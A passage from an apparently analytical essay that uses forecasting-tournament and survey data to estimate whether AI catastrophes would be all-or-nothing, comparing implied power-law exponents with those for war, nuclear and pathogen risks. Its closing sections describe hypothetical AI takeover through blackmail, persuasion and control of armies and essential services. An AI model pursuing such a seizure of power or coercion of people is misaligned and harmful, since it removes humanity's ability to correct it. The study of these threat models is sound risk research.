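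Whether a conflict would be all-or-nothing therefore depends partly on what the winner would gain from the losers' survival. If an AI system had goals that included human welfare, or still needed people to maintain its equipment, partial defeats would remain likely. If it needed nothing from people, their survival would depend on how hard they were to reach and kill. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament argued that an AI would gain little from killing people in remote places, much as Clare argued about the Second World War.

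### What forecasts imply about the curve

That tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and 89 experts. The organisers asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and for the probability that it would cause extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Both questions covered the period up to 2100. Extinction kills about ten times as many people as the lower threshold, so the implied exponent is

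a = log₁₀(probability of killing 10% / probability of extinction)

For the AI experts, this is log₁₀(12/3), or 0.60. The forecasts below are the medians that Rose Hadshar and the organisers reported.

| Cause and forecasters | Kills more than 10% | Extinction | Share of catastrophes that become extinctions | Implied exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% | 0.60 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 0.75 |
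| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% | 1.7 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 1.9 |

Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. The exponents for AI are close to the 0.53 that Clauset found for interstate wars.

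A power law can pass through any two points of this kind, so this resemblance is not evidence that AI conflicts would follow the war curve. Two forecasts cannot show how likely the death tolls between them are. The experts gave a 9% chance to catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity but not everyone. The chance that AI would kill at least half of humanity would be 3% if all of those catastrophes killed just over a tenth, and 12% if they all killed nine-tenths. A power law gives about 4.6%.

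Forecasters may also be combining two futures, one in which AI stays limited and causes only moderate disasters, and another in which it becomes superintelligent and wins completely. Averaging the two could produce an exponent of 0.6 even if neither future had a continuous range of outcomes. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.225% overall, but at 1% if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070.

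The implied exponent also falls when forecasts run to 2050 instead of 2030, from 1.24 to 0.66 for experts and from 2.0 to 1.4 for superforecasters. Both groups expected later AI catastrophes to be more likely to become total, which conflicts with the idea of a stationary process. An older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom comes closest to the all-or-nothing view. Its respondents gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of killing a billion people by 2100 and the same chance of causing extinction, which implies an exponent of zero.

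None of these forecasters has a track record over such long periods. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Forecasts from the superforecasters and experts who best predicted other participants' answers implied higher exponents, about 1.3 and 1.1 respectively, though only five of these participants were experts.

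Newer forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also cover smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by then was 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. Converting these probabilities into rates and connecting them with a power law gives an exponent of only about 0.2 to 0.3.

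With an exponent this low, more than half of the catastrophes that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone. The low exponent could reflect a gap in the middle of the distribution, since forecasters who expected few moderate disasters would produce a similarly flat line. The first question also counts expensive events that kill nobody, which raises its probability and makes the line steeper than it would be for deaths alone. The survey had no question about extinction, so its results cannot settle whether conflict involving AI would be all-or-nothing.

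Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to divide probability among five levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks up to 2030. They gave substantial probability to the middle levels as well as the highest, which counts against a strict all-or-nothing view for the next few years. The survey provides little information about the largest disasters, because the highest level includes everything from just over a million deaths to extinction.

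### A total defeat without deaths

People can lose control of their future without dying. An AI system might take over governments and armies through blackmail, persuasion or control of essential services, and leave everyone alive but unable to resist. This would be a very small event if measured by deaths, but as large as extinction if measured by how much control people had lost. A nuclear war could instead kill a billion people but leave the survivors in charge.

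Loss of control is more likely than death to be all-or-nothing. An actor that controls the army, the police and the communications network can usually seize whatever power remains, but it can still choose how many people to kill. In the lawful outcome that Barnett considers plausible, AI systems could own almost everything while people are richer than they are today. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on whether people could still change the arrangement if it began to harm them.

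Many surveys combine mass death and permanent loss of power. The severity scale in the MIT FutureTech study by Saeri and colleagues puts permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as more than a million deaths. A 2023 survey of AI researchers used a single question to ask for the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Neither survey can show how much of the danger its respondents expected to come from killing.

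Forecasters could distinguish these possibilities by estimating the chance that AI will kill at least 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% of humanity, and answering similar questions about lasting loss of political control. If some of a forecaster's answers were nearly equal and others were far apart, that would suggest the forecaster expects outcomes to cluster in two ranges, with few in between. Researchers would also need each person's answers, because an average across people who expect different outcomes can look continuous even when no individual forecast is.
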